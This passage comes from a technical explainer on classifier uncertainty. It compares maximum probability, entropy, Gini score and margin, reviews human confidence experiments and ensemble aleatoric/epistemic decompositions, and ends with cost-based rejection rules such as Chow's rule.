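For m = 0.6, only one class can have probability 0.6, so entropy is lowest when the remaining 0.4 goes to a single other class, as in output C. With five classes, entropy is highest when the 0.4 is split evenly among the other four, as in output B. Every other five-class prediction with a maximum of 0.6 therefore has an entropy between 0.97 and 1.77 bits.

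| Maximum probability | Lowest entropy (bits) | Highest, 5 classes | Highest, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 1.47 |
| 0.6 | 0.97 | 1.77 | 4.96 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 5.98 |
| 0.4 | 1.52 | 2.17 | 6.95 |
| 0.3 | 1.90 | 2.28 | 7.86 |

Maximum probability and entropy can rank two predictions differently only if the ranges of entropy possible at their maximum probabilities overlap. With five classes, a prediction with a maximum of 0.9 always has lower entropy than one with a maximum of 0.6, because the first can have at most 0.67 bits and the second has at least 0.97. The ranges for maxima of 0.5 and 0.6 mostly overlap, which is why the two measures can rank A and B differently. With 1,000 classes, even the ranges for 0.9 and 0.6 overlap.

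The highest entropies come from very small probabilities. If a prediction has a maximum of 0.9 and 999 other classes share the remaining 0.1 equally, each gets about 0.0001. Spreading the 0.1 this way gives about one bit more entropy than putting it all on a single class. Checking whether a probability of 0.0001 is right would take tens of thousands of inputs, so with many classes, entropy can depend heavily on probabilities that nobody has tested.

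These limits show how much the two measures can differ, not how often large differences occur. A trained classifier is unlikely to spread the remaining probability evenly over the other 999 classes, so its entropy is probably well below the upper limit in practice.

### What entropy implies about the maximum

A low entropy guarantees a high maximum, whatever the number of classes. One minus the maximum is never more than half the entropy in bits:

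1 − m ≤ H/2

For maxima of at least 0.5, this holds because the entropy is at least h(m), which is concave and falls from 1 bit at m = 0.5 to 0 bits at m = 1. It therefore lies on or above the straight line between those points, which is 2(1 − m). For maxima below 0.5, every probability is at most m, so the entropy is at least log₂(1/m). This equals 2(1 − m) at m = 0.5 and grows faster than 2(1 − m) as m falls.

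| Output | One minus the maximum | Half the entropy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.49 |

Output A meets the limit exactly, C comes close, and B is far from it. Hu and Xing credit Kovalevskij with deriving the first upper limit on error in terms of entropy in 1965. They list three pairs of researchers who independently derived such limits over the next five years.

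The limit is uninformative once the entropy reaches 2 bits, because 1 − m is always below 1. Sason and Verdú also list a limit that is tighter above 1 bit, 1 − m ≤ 1 − 2^(−H). For B, it gives 0.71 instead of 0.89, but the true value is 0.40.

The half-entropy limit on one minus the maximum probability also holds for averages. If the top-class probability is calibrated, the average of one minus the maximum is the error rate, so a classifier with an average entropy of 0.2 bits makes mistakes on at most 10% of inputs. But a high average entropy doesn't imply a high error rate. If every prediction had a maximum of 0.9 and an entropy of 1.47 bits, the error rate would still be 10%.

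### Effects of the class list

Both numbers depend on the list of classes, which the person who builds the classifier chooses. Suppose we replace "dog" in output C with four breeds, and the photograph gives no clue about the breed. The 0.4 becomes four probabilities of 0.1, so the nonzero probabilities are the same as B's. The entropy rises from 0.97 to 1.77 bits, and the maximum stays at 0.6.

Splitting a class with probability p adds p times the entropy of the split, which here is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 bits. If the photograph showed that any dog in it must be a poodle, the split would add nothing. Sason and Verdú prove that an even split gives the most entropy, so splitting a class into L subclasses adds at most p log₂ L bits.

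Splitting a class can also affect the maximum probability, because splitting the top class lowers it. If we instead split "cat" in output C into two equally likely breeds, the probabilities become 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The maximum falls from 0.6 to 0.4, and the predicted class changes from cat to dog, although a cat is still the more likely animal. The entropy rises by 0.6 bits to 1.57.

The added uncertainty is real if the breed is part of the label. If only the species matters, adding up the breed probabilities within each species before computing either measure removes the effect of the split.

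Adding unrelated classes can also change both numbers. Output B comes from a score of 1.79 for cat and 0 for each of the other four animals. With five more animals, each scoring 0, softmax would divide the exponential of the cat's score, about 6, by 15 instead of 10. The maximum would fall to 0.4, and the entropy would rise to 2.87 bits. A well-trained network should learn to give very low scores to animals that never visit the garden, so this is mainly a problem when someone adds classes without enough data to train on them.

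*Confidence Is Detection-Like in High-Dimensional Spaces* describes a similar effect in a model of human confidence. The simulated observer must choose between two stimuli but assigns probabilities to a longer list. Confidence is the probability of the chosen stimulus over the whole list, so the extra stimuli lower it even though the observer cannot choose them.

### Dividing entropy by log K

Entropy can be as high as log₂ K, so many people divide it by log₂ K to get a score between 0 and 1. With five classes, A, B and C then score 0.43, 0.76 and 0.42. Software that uses natural logarithms gives the same score if it divides by ln K instead, and complete uncertainty scores 1 for every classifier.

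If the number of classes is fixed, every entropy is divided by the same constant, so the order of the inputs stays the same and B still ranks as more uncertain than A.

Normalized entropy is still hard to compare between classifiers with different numbers of classes. An even split between two labels scores 1.00 with two classes, 0.43 with five and 0.10 with 1,000, although someone choosing between the two labels is equally unsure in each case. A threshold of 0.5 would flag the split in the first classifier but miss it in the other two. With 1,000 classes, that threshold equals 4.98 bits, slightly more than the entropy of an even split among 31 classes.

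Normalising entropy doesn't undo the effect of splitting a class either. When four breeds replace "dog" in output C, the number of classes rises from five to eight, and the normalised entropy rises from 0.42 to 0.59. Adding classes with zero predicted probability lowers the normalised entropy but leaves ordinary entropy unchanged.

2^H is often easier to interpret when comparing ambiguity across class lists. It is the number of equally likely classes that would have the same entropy, which is 2.0 for A, 3.4 for B and 1.96 for C. An even split between two labels gives 2 however long the list is. Splitting classes still raises this number, so the comparison is fair only if the labels are equally detailed.

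### Rényi entropy, the Gini score and the margin

Maximum probability and Shannon entropy are closely related. Both belong to a family that the mathematician Alfréd Rényi introduced, with one member for each value of a number α, called the order:

H_α = (1/(1 − α)) log₂ Σᵢ pᵢ^α

Raising probabilities to a high power makes the small ones negligible, so a higher order α gives more weight to the most likely classes. At α = 0, the formula gives the logarithm of the number of classes with nonzero probability. As α approaches 1, it becomes Shannon entropy. As α grows without limit, it becomes log₂(1/m), which depends only on the maximum and is known as min-entropy. Min-entropy and one minus the maximum rank inputs identically.

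| Order | A (bits) | B (bits) | C (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.32 | 1.00 |
| 1 (Shannon entropy) | 1.00 | 1.77 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.32 | 0.94 |
| Infinite (min-entropy) | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

A stays at 1 bit at every order because its two probabilities are equal. B falls steadily as the order rises and drops below A at an order of about 3.8. Entropy and maximum probability therefore rank A and B differently because they give different weight to small probabilities.

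The limits described earlier extend to other Rényi entropies. *Sharp Bounds on Arimoto's Conditional Rényi Entropies Between Two Distinct Orders* (Sakai and Iwata, 2017) bounds one Rényi entropy when another is known, using the same two kinds of distribution. One has a single large entry with the remainder split evenly, and the other has as many equal entries as will fit.

The Gini score, 1 − Σᵢ pᵢ², ranks inputs in the same order as the Rényi entropy of order 2. It is the probability that two labels drawn independently from the predicted distribution differ. If that distribution matches the distribution of annotators' answers, the score is the chance that two annotators disagree.

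The Gini score is also much less sensitive than entropy to a large number of classes. For a maximum probability of 0.6, the Gini score lies between 0.48 and 0.60 with five classes. With 1,000 classes, its upper limit rises only to 0.64, while the upper limit on entropy rises from 1.77 to 4.96 bits. Sason and Verdú give this limit on the Gini score and credit it to Cover and Hart. The Gini score is a good compromise for using the whole distribution without letting hundreds of tiny probabilities dominate the result.

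The margin is the largest probability minus the second largest. A small margin means that two classes are nearly tied.

| Score | A | B | C | Most to least uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minus the maximum | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | A, then B and C tied |
| Shannon entropy (bits) | 1.00 | 1.77 | 0.97 | B, A, C |
| Gini score | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.48 | B, A, C |
| Margin (low is uncertain) | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.20 | A, C, B |

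Of the three outputs, B is the most uncertain by entropy and the least uncertain by margin. Changes to the class list also affect the two measures differently. Splitting "dog" into four breeds in output C raises the margin from 0.2 to 0.5 and also raises the entropy, so the photograph looks clearer by margin but less clear by entropy.

With two classes, all these scores rank inputs by ambiguity in the same order. The margin is 2m − 1 and the Gini score is 2m(1 − m), so both depend only on the maximum probability m. With more classes, the best score depends on how serious each kind of mistake is and which kind of ambiguity someone wants to find.

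### How people turn probabilities into confidence

People also reduce several possibilities to one feeling of confidence. The leading theory in psychology was that this confidence follows the probability that the chosen answer is right, which is the maximum probability. Most experiments used only two options, so they could not distinguish the effects of the maximum, the margin and entropy.

Li and Ma (2020) therefore used three alternatives in *Confidence reports in decision-making with multiple alternatives violate the Bayesian confidence hypothesis*. Participants saw three groups of coloured dots and one black dot, decided which group the black dot belonged to, and rated their confidence on a four-point scale. The groups had known shapes, so Li and Ma could calculate the probability of each group for any position of the black dot. They allowed for noise in how people perceive the dots and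 work out the probabilities, then tested which score best explained the choices and ratings.

The margin gave the best fit in all three experiments. The table shows its lead in AIC, summed over participants. AIC measures how well a model fits the data, with a penalty for extra parameters.

| Experiment | Participants | Lead over maximum | Lead over entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: groups in a row | 13 | 391 | 1,937 |
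| 2: groups in two dimensions | 11 | 541 | 1,631 |
| 3: groups in a row, with feedback | 11 | 100 | 1,113 |

The clearest difference appeared when two of the three groups were close together. Participants were least confident when the black dot was near the centres of those two groups, and only the margin reproduced this pattern. The margin's lead over the maximum probability was smaller in the third experiment, where more of the black dots were in places where every score predicts high confidence. Simulations showed that this alone could explain the smaller lead.

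Li and Ma suggest that people report how sure they are of having made the best available choice, instead of how likely they are to be right. For example, someone who believed output B and answered "cat" would expect to be wrong 40% of the time, but no other answer is nearly as likely. With output C, a small error in the probabilities could make "dog" the better answer.

In *A novel behavioral paradigm reveals the nature of confidence computation*, Xue, Shekhar and Rahnev (2024) asked people which of three colours was most common in a cloud of dots. The difference between the two strongest impressions explained their confidence better than the probability of being right did for 17 of 25 participants in one experiment and 11 of 15 in another.

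They also tested what happens when the weaker options become more equal. Changing the numbers of dots from 98, 84 and 48 to 98, 72 and 60 made people much more accurate but no more confident. This doesn't obviously support the margin as the basis of confidence, since the top colour's lead grew from 14 dots to 26. However, the fitted model uses noisy impressions of the colours, not exact counts, so its predictions can differ from those based on dot counts.

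In *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation* (Shekhar, Fung and colleagues, 2025), sixty participants identified noisy handwritten digits from 1 to 8 and rated their confidence. The researchers gave a neural network the same kind of images and tested seven ways of turning its outputs into confidence ratings. The difference between the two highest raw scores, before conversion to probabilities, fit the participants' ratings best. It beat the difference between the two highest probabilities by an average of 16 AIC points per participant, entropy by 22 and the probability of the chosen answer by 81.

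In a softmax classifier, the difference between two classes' raw scores is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. It is 0 for A, 1.79 for B and 0.41 for C, so it ranks these three outputs in the same order as the margin. Unlike the margin, it does not change when other classes are added, and temperature scaling cannot change how it ranks inputs.

However, the comparison may contain an error. One of the seven rules takes the probability p of the chosen digit and subtracts the average probability of the other seven. The result is (8p − 1)/7, which is p on a different scale, and Li and Ma had already pointed out that such a rule is equivalent to the maximum. Shekhar and colleagues fitted the cut-offs between ratings freely, so this rule and the maximum should have fitted equally well, but they ended up 69 AIC points apart. This suggests a mistake in the fitting or in calculating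 the scores, so the 16-point lead over the probability margin is weak evidence that people use raw scores instead of probabilities.

Earlier results also conflict. According to Shekhar and colleagues, a 2023 three-option experiment by Comay and colleagues favoured the same rescaled probability over the margin. There is fairly good evidence that confidence follows the two strongest options, but it doesn't show exactly how people compare them.

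The margin is not necessarily the best measure of label ambiguity. Shekhar and colleagues themselves suggest that softmax confidence and entropy may suit neural networks better when the goal is to understand a network's performance, because they use all the available information. Annotators' confidence ratings may disagree with a classifier's entropy even when its probabilities are right, so the labels annotators choose are a better test of entropy than the confidence they report.

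## Combining several models' predictions

An ensemble produces several predicted distributions for the same input, one from each model. We can get a single uncertainty score by averaging the distributions and taking the entropy or maximum of the result, or by taking the entropy or maximum of each distribution and averaging those values. The two methods can give very different scores for the same input. Many researchers treat the difference as epistemic uncertainty, which would leave the average of the individual models' scores as a measure of how ambiguous the label is.

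### Averaging before or after summarising

The most common ensemble, a deep ensemble, consists of copies of one network trained from different random starting weights. *probly* (2026), a software library and benchmark for uncertainty methods, uses ten copies. Monte Carlo dropout uses only one trained network and makes several predictions for each input, switching off a different random part of the network each time.

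Let p⁽ᵐ⁾ be the distribution that model m predicts, M the number of models, and p̄ the average of the M distributions. There are then three entropy measures:

Entropy of the mean = H(p̄)

Mean entropy = (1/M) Σₘ H(p⁽ᵐ⁾)

Mutual information = entropy of the mean − mean entropy

Maximum probability has two matching versions. One takes the largest entry of p̄, and the other averages the models' own maxima. Subtracting either from 1 gives an uncertainty score.

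The table shows all five numbers for two models that must choose between cat and dog.

| Predictions (cat, dog) | Entropy of the mean (bits) | Mean entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | One minus the maximum of the mean | One minus the average maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement: (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Conflict: (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99) | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
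| Same top class: (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The average distribution is (0.5, 0.5) in both of the first two rows, so any number computed from it is the same for both. Mean entropy and the average of the models' maximum probabilities differ between the rows, because each model in the row with conflicting predictions gives one label a probability close to 1.

Mutual information equals the average KL divergence of the models' predictions from their mean, so it is zero only if all the models predict the same distribution. The gap between the two maximum-probability scores is a cruder measure of disagreement. It is zero whenever the models share a top class, as in the last row, even if their confidence differs greatly.

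With two classes, a single model's entropy and maximum probability always rank inputs by uncertainty in the same order, but the orders can differ when each measure is averaged over several models. Suppose two models predict (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) for one photograph, and both predict (0.8, 0.2) for another. The first photograph is more uncertain by one minus the average maximum probability (0.25 against 0.20), but the second is more uncertain by mean entropy (0.72 bits against 0.50). If the models' distributions are averaged first, the two measures again give the same order, because both are computed from a single distribution.

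### The case for mean entropy as aleatoric uncertainty

If we knew which model was right, its entropy would be the aleatoric uncertainty, because no epistemic uncertainty would remain. We don't know, so we average the entropy over the models that might be right. Wimmer and colleagues give this as the standard argument for mean entropy. Mutual information is then how much we would expect to learn about the label by finding out which model is right. That would remove 0.92 of the 1 bit of uncertainty in the conflict example and none in the agreement example.

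In *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024) call mean entropy the best approximation of the true model's aleatoric uncertainty, given a set of possible models and their probabilities. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) defends mutual information as conceptually well founded and successful in practice, but acknowledges that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are often hard to separate.

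The choice of disagreement measure may not matter much. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026) compared mutual information with the standard deviation of the predicted probability across models. The two measures ranked test samples similarly, with rank correlations between 0.85 and 0.98.

The entropy measures are easy to mix up. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (Barton, Sahlén and colleagues, 2026) defines the aleatoric part as the mean entropy but the epistemic part as the entropy of the mean, which is the total in the standard formula. By that definition, two models that both predict (0.5, 0.5) have 1 bit of epistemic uncertainty, although they agree completely. Comparing published figures therefore requires checking the formulas as well as the names.

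### Objections to the split

Wimmer and colleagues accept the arithmetic but dispute that mean entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty, pointing out that it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true value.

The mean entropy of several models' predictions can overestimate label ambiguity because models trained on the same data often share gaps. If the training data contains no hairless cats, two models might both predict (0.5, 0.5) for a clear picture of one. Their mean entropy is then 1 bit, when the true value is zero.

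Mean entropy can also underestimate ambiguity. Suppose a dusk picture is truly half cat and half dog, and two overfitted networks have learned to be nearly certain about every picture. One chooses cat and the other dog, as in the conflict example. Mean entropy is only 0.08 bits, which suggests that the picture is clear, while the entropy of the mean is 1 bit, which is correct. When models are overconfident, averaging their distributions before computing entropy can therefore give a better estimate of ambiguity.

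Another objection concerns complete ignorance, as in the earlier case of a person who considers every bias of a coin equally likely. The true aleatoric uncertainty could be anything from 0 to 1 bit, but the formulas give 0.72 bits of aleatoric and 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty. Mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit only when the probability is equally likely to be exactly 0 or exactly 1. A person who believes this knows more than the first, because they know that the coin always lands on the same side, though not which side. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict more than ignorance.

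They also doubt that total uncertainty should equal the sum of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Before any training, both total and epistemic uncertainty should be at their maximum. If those maximums are equal, aleatoric uncertainty must be zero under the sum, even for a label with two equally likely values.

The experiments used ensembles of ten networks and the Laplace approximation, which draws variations of a single trained network. Enlarging the training set from 1% to 100% of the available images lowered mean entropy in three of four cases, even though the test images, and therefore their true ambiguity, stayed the same. Shrinking the images to as little as 3 by 3 pixels, which makes many labels impossible to determine, generally raised mean entropy. Mean entropy can therefore respond to ambiguity even if its level is wrong.

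The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on the method. Wimmer and colleagues trained models to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, then tested them on shapes closer and closer to squares. The deep ensemble showed higher aleatoric uncertainty, roughly as they expected, but the Laplace approximation attributed most of the increase to epistemic uncertainty. The two methods can't both be right about the same shapes, and it isn't obvious that the deep ensemble was, because a rectangle slightly taller than it is wide still has a definite label.

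### Matching the measure to the model that predicts

Schweighofer and colleagues instead define total uncertainty as the cross-entropy between the distribution used for prediction and the true model's distribution. This cross-entropy is the sum of the predicting distribution's entropy, which they call aleatoric uncertainty, and that distribution's KL divergence from the true model's distribution, which they call epistemic uncertainty.

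The aleatoric part then depends only on which model makes the prediction:

| Source of the prediction | Aleatoric part | Value in the conflict example (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed model | That model's entropy | 0.08 |
| The average of all models | Entropy of the mean | 1.00 |
| A model drawn at random each time | Mean entropy | 0.08 |

Computing the epistemic part requires a substitute for the unknown true model. The substitute can be a single reference model, the average of the ensemble, or every model in turn. Combining these three options with the three sources of the prediction gives nine measures. Mutual information is the epistemic part when a random model makes the prediction and the ensemble average replaces the true model.

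*Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023) objects that the average need not match the true model's prediction, and proposes comparing every model with every other instead. This pairwise divergence is never smaller than mutual information and can be much larger. In the conflict example, it is 3.25 bits, although the uncertainty about a two-class label cannot exceed 1 bit. It also grows without limit as the two conflicting models approach complete certainty, so it is hard to interpret as an amount of uncertainty about the label.

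Schweighofer and colleagues tested the nine measures with ensembles of ten networks on four image datasets. They rejected up to half of the predictions, starting with the most uncertain, and averaged the accuracy on the rest. When the predictions came from the average of the models, the entropy of the mean scored 90.2, and mean entropy and mutual information both scored 90.1, compared with 89.2 for the entropy of one model and 83.0 for the baseline. Using several models clearly helped, but it made little difference whether the averaging was done before or after computing the entropy.

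This test measures how well a score finds mistakes. It doesn't show which number is closest to the entropy of the true label distribution, and under their definition the aleatoric part isn't meant to match that entropy. The aleatoric part describes the predicting model, so the same photograph can have 0.08 bits or 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty depending on how someone uses the ensemble.

### A credal measure based on maximum probability

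We can keep the whole range of predictions instead of averaging them. A credal set contains every distribution considered plausible. For an ensemble, this is usually the models' predictions and all their weighted averages. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (González-García, Chau and colleagues, 2026) uses distances between distributions to measure the uncertainty in such a set.

One definition of a single distribution's aleatoric uncertainty is its distance from the nearest completely certain prediction. With total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of probabilities, this distance equals one minus the maximum probability. For example, the distance from (0.6, 0.4) to (1, 0) is half of 0.4 + 0.4, which is 0.4.

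A credal set has a range of aleatoric values, one for each distribution in it. The epistemic part is half the largest distance between any two of its distributions. To find the total, we take each class's lowest probability across the models, then subtract the largest of these from 1.

| Predictions | Aleatoric range | Epistemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Conflict | 0.01–0.50 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
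| Same top class | 0.10–0.40 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

For the conflict example, the range reflects the uncertainty about the photograph's ambiguity better than a mean entropy of 0.08 bits does. The photograph is almost unambiguous if one of the two models is right, but as ambiguous as possible if the true label probabilities lie halfway between their predictions. We can't tell which is the case from the predictions alone.

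González-García and colleagues rank inputs by the lower end of the range and break ties with the upper end. They rejected uncertain predictions on 64 tabular datasets and measured the area under the curve of accuracy against rejection rate. This maximum-probability ranking scored the same as ranking by the lowest entropy in the set: 89.2 on the 59 datasets with at most ten classes and 92.9 on the five with more. For epistemic uncertainty, the distance measure scored 86.8 on the datasets with at most ten classes, compared with 79.5 for the entropy-based measure.

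A single bad model can distort this approach's ranking, a weakness that González-García and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose nine models predict (0.5, 0.5) and a tenth, badly overconfident model predicts (0.99, 0.01). The lower end of the range drops from 0.5 to 0.01, so their ranking would place the photograph among the clearest. Mean entropy would fall only from 1 bit to 0.91. An average is therefore safer for finding ambiguous inputs when the models in an ensemble vary in quality.

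### The benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) is the broadest test of whether the two parts are separate in practice. It compares nineteen methods on CIFAR-10 and eighteen of them on ImageNet. Twelve of the methods, including deep ensembles of five networks and Monte Carlo dropout, produce several predictions per input. The others, including an ordinary network trained with cross-entropy, produce a single uncertainty score.

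For methods that produce several predictions, the comparison included up to fourteen ways of reducing them to one number. Among these were the entropy of the mean prediction, the mean entropy of the individual predictions, both versions of maximum probability, and several measures of disagreement. The comparison also included an average that multiplies the models' probabilities together instead of adding them.

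On ImageNet, the rank correlation between mean entropy and mutual information was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve. An image with high estimated aleatoric uncertainty therefore almost always had high estimated epistemic uncertainty too, so using both measures added little information.

Some correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates is unavoidable. ImageNet contains fewer ambiguous images than clear ones, so networks have less chance to learn about ambiguous images, and their epistemic uncertainty on them really is higher. To estimate the size of this effect, Mucsányi and colleagues replaced the aleatoric estimate with the entropy of human annotators' labels and correlated it with the models' disagreement. The correlation was at most 0.45 on ImageNet and 0.39 on CIFAR-10. They attribute the much higher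 correlations between the estimates to a failure of the formulas.

The correlation of 0.45 is probably too low, because annotators agreed completely on many images, which produces ties, and their votes on the rest are noisy. Both tend to weaken a correlation. But it would take a lot of noise to reduce a true correlation of 0.9 to 0.45, so I don't expect ties and noise to explain the whole gap.

Mucsányi and colleagues also tested how well each method's score tracked human label entropy on ImageNet. Almost all the rank correlations were between 0.37 and 0.46, and no method was clearly best. The exception was the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an input lies from the training data in the network's feature space. Its score was unrelated to human disagreement, which is reasonable for a method designed to detect unfamiliar inputs. They suggest pairing it with an ordinary network's uncertainty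 score. The two scores had a correlation of only 0.15, so they carry different information.

The summaries that the theory recommends were often not the best. Mutual information tracked human label entropy notably well, although it is meant to measure something else, and mean entropy was almost always better than mutual information at detecting unfamiliar images. Measures of disagreement were among the worst summaries for finding a deep ensemble's mistakes, but they were as good as the rest for another method. One of the strongest methods did no better than an ordinary single network when restricted to the recommended summaries.

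They therefore advise choosing the summary by its performance on the task. For label ambiguity, this requires some inputs with several human votes each. These inputs should be separate from those used for the final test, because the best of fourteen scores will be ahead partly by luck. They should also come from the data the classifier will be used on, because the ranking of methods and summaries by correlation with human label entropy was almost unrelated between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with a rank correlation of 0.08.

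Another experiment supports the objection that mean entropy depends on how much the models have learned. As the training set grew from 10% to 100% of CIFAR-10, the deep ensemble's mean entropy on the same test images fell by 64%, and its mutual information fell by 77%. In *JUCAL*, the aleatoric uncertainty of calibrated text classifiers did not consistently fall with more training data. Calibration may therefore reduce the problem, but the experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

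### Later evidence

Schweighofer and colleagues also found that many of their measures were highly correlated on familiar CIFAR-10 images, but most of the correlations were low on pictures from a very different dataset. Mucsányi and colleagues saw little or no such drop when they mildly corrupted their test images, so inputs may have to be much less familiar before the correlations fall. Differences between the measures would then help detect unfamiliar inputs, but not find ambiguous ones among ordinary photographs.

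Another research group disputes that high correlation is a failure. According to *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), the group argues that valid estimates of the two uncertainties must correlate where noise and difficulty occur together. The group proposes testing instead whether each estimate changes with its own kind of uncertainty and not with the other. Deep ensembles with the entropy split did best on this test, but no method fully passed.

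The argument is right in principle, but correlations above 0.9 would require the true uncertainties to be almost as strongly correlated. Estimates based on human labels are much lower, which makes that unlikely even if those estimates are somewhat too low.

In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) combined real inputs with simulated outcomes so that they could calculate the true uncertainty values and check estimates against them. Most of the 17 methods they tested tracked the spread of plausible answers more closely than the predictor's full expected error, because they missed the predictor's bias. The outcomes were numbers instead of classes, but disagreement within an ensemble of classifiers also fails to reveal a mistake that all its members share. For example, the two models that both give the hairless cat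 (0.5, 0.5) have a mutual information of zero.

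## Choosing a number and a threshold for flagging inputs

The choice between maximum probability and entropy depends on what someone will do with the prediction. If the classifier has to name one class and all errors are equally serious, maximum probability is the right number. Entropy suits people who use the whole predicted distribution. When some errors are worse than others, neither number is enough, and we have to calculate the expected loss of each possible answer.

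### The loss behind each number

A loss measures how bad a prediction was once we know the label. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, use a general entropy, defined for any loss as the lowest expected loss that someone who knows the true label distribution can achieve. Maximum probability, Shannon entropy and the Gini score each come from a different loss. As before, q is the true label distribution and p is the predicted one.

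Zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Predicting class i is wrong with probability 1 − qᵢ, so predicting the most likely class gives the lowest expected loss, 1 − max qᵢ.

Log loss is the cross-entropy from the section on training. Its expected value is lowest when p equals q, so the lowest expected loss is the Shannon entropy H(q).

Brier loss compares the prediction with a list that has 1 for the class that occurred and 0 for the others, and adds up the squared differences. Class i occurs with probability qᵢ, so it contributes on average

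qᵢ(1 − pᵢ)² + (1 − qᵢ)pᵢ² = (pᵢ − qᵢ)² + qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)

The first term on the right is zero when p equals q. The remaining terms add up to 1 − Σᵢ qᵢ², which is the Gini score.

For the dusk pictures (60% cats and 40% dogs), the lowest expected losses are an error rate of 0.4, a log loss of 0.97 bits, and a Brier loss of 0.48. We can compute all three from the predicted distribution if it is right.

Zero-one loss suits a classifier that sorts photographs into folders, because only the named class matters. Grünwald and Dawid give coding and a form of gambling as problems for which log loss is clearly appropriate. In coding, entropy is essentially the shortest achievable average message length. Few people use a classifier for either purpose, but many pass its probabilities to another program or person. Log loss and Brier loss are both reasonable for that use, because both penalise wrong probabilities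 even when the top class is right.

### Chow's rule

Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1 and that referring an input to a person costs c. If the probabilities are right, answering costs 1 − m on average, where m is the maximum probability. Referral is therefore cheaper when

1 − m > c

Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, credit this cost-based approach to a 1970 paper by Chow, and the rule is called Chow's rule. If a mistake costs £10 and a check costs £4.50, c is 4.50/10 = 0.45, and we should refer every input whose maximum predicted probability is below 1 − 0.45 = 0.55.

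With this cost, Chow's rule refers output A (an even split between cat and dog) but answers B (0.6 for cat and 0.1 for each other animal) and C (0.6 for cat and 0.4 for dog). No entropy threshold does the same. B has higher entropy than A, so any threshold that flags A also flags B.

| Rule | Outputs referred | Expected cost of all three |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum below 0.55 | A | 1.25 |
| Entropy above 0.90 bits | A, B, C | 1.35 |
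| Entropy above 0.98 bits | A, B | 1.30 |
| Entropy above 1.50 bits | B | 1.35 |
| Entropy above 2.00 bits | None | 1.30 |

The maximum predicted probability is never below 1/K, so the estimated chance of error is never above 1 − 1/K. Referral is therefore never worthwhile if its cost, as a fraction of the cost of an error, exceeds 1 − 1/K, which is 0.5 with two classes and 0.8 with five.

The decision under Chow's rule depends only on which side of the threshold a probability falls, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. If c is 0.2, the decision is the same whether the top class has a probability of 0.88 or 0.96. Calibration therefore matters most near the threshold. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that the rule requires exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice, but that requirement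 is stricter than necessary.

Errors in the predicted probabilities cause harm when they move inputs across the threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and referrals when the probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Suppose that, at a maximum of 0.7, the animal classifier is right 70% of the time when it predicts "cat" but only 50% of the time when it predicts "fox". If a referral is 0.45 times as bad as an error, we should accept the "cat" predictions and refer the "fox" ones, which a single threshold cannot do.

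Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, extend the argument to other losses. They prove that referring inputs in order of expected loss, highest first, gives the lowest expected loss on the rest, averaged over all referral rates. The uncertainty score should therefore come from the loss we use to judge the result. They tested this with a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, that predicted types of forest cover. The matching score did best for each of the three losses tested, and the effect was clearest for zero-one loss.

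The advantage can be small, however. In *On the performance of uncertainty estimation methods for deep-learning based image classification*, Cattelan and Silva compared maximum probability and entropy on the same predictions from two kinds of network, each trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The two numbers were about equally good at removing errors, though maximum probability was slightly better. Predictions like B, with the remainder spread evenly, were probably uncommon.

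For an ensemble, the proof by Hofman and colleagues supports using one minus the maximum of the averaged distribution, because that is the expected error of the ensemble's answer. Cattelan and Silva found that this score was the best or close to the best at most referral rates, including in comparison with measures of disagreement.

### Errors with different costs

A photograph with predicted probabilities of 0.6 for cat and 0.4 for dog has the same maximum probability and entropy as one with 0.6 for cat and 0.4 for horse. Suppose calling a horse a cat has a loss of 10 and every other mistake has a loss of 1. Answering "cat" then has an expected loss of 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for the first photograph and 0.4 × 10 = 4 for the second.

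Franc and colleagues state the optimal rule for any set of losses. For each possible answer, we multiply each class's probability by the loss from giving that answer when that class is correct, and add up the results. We give the answer with the lowest total, unless referral has a lower loss.

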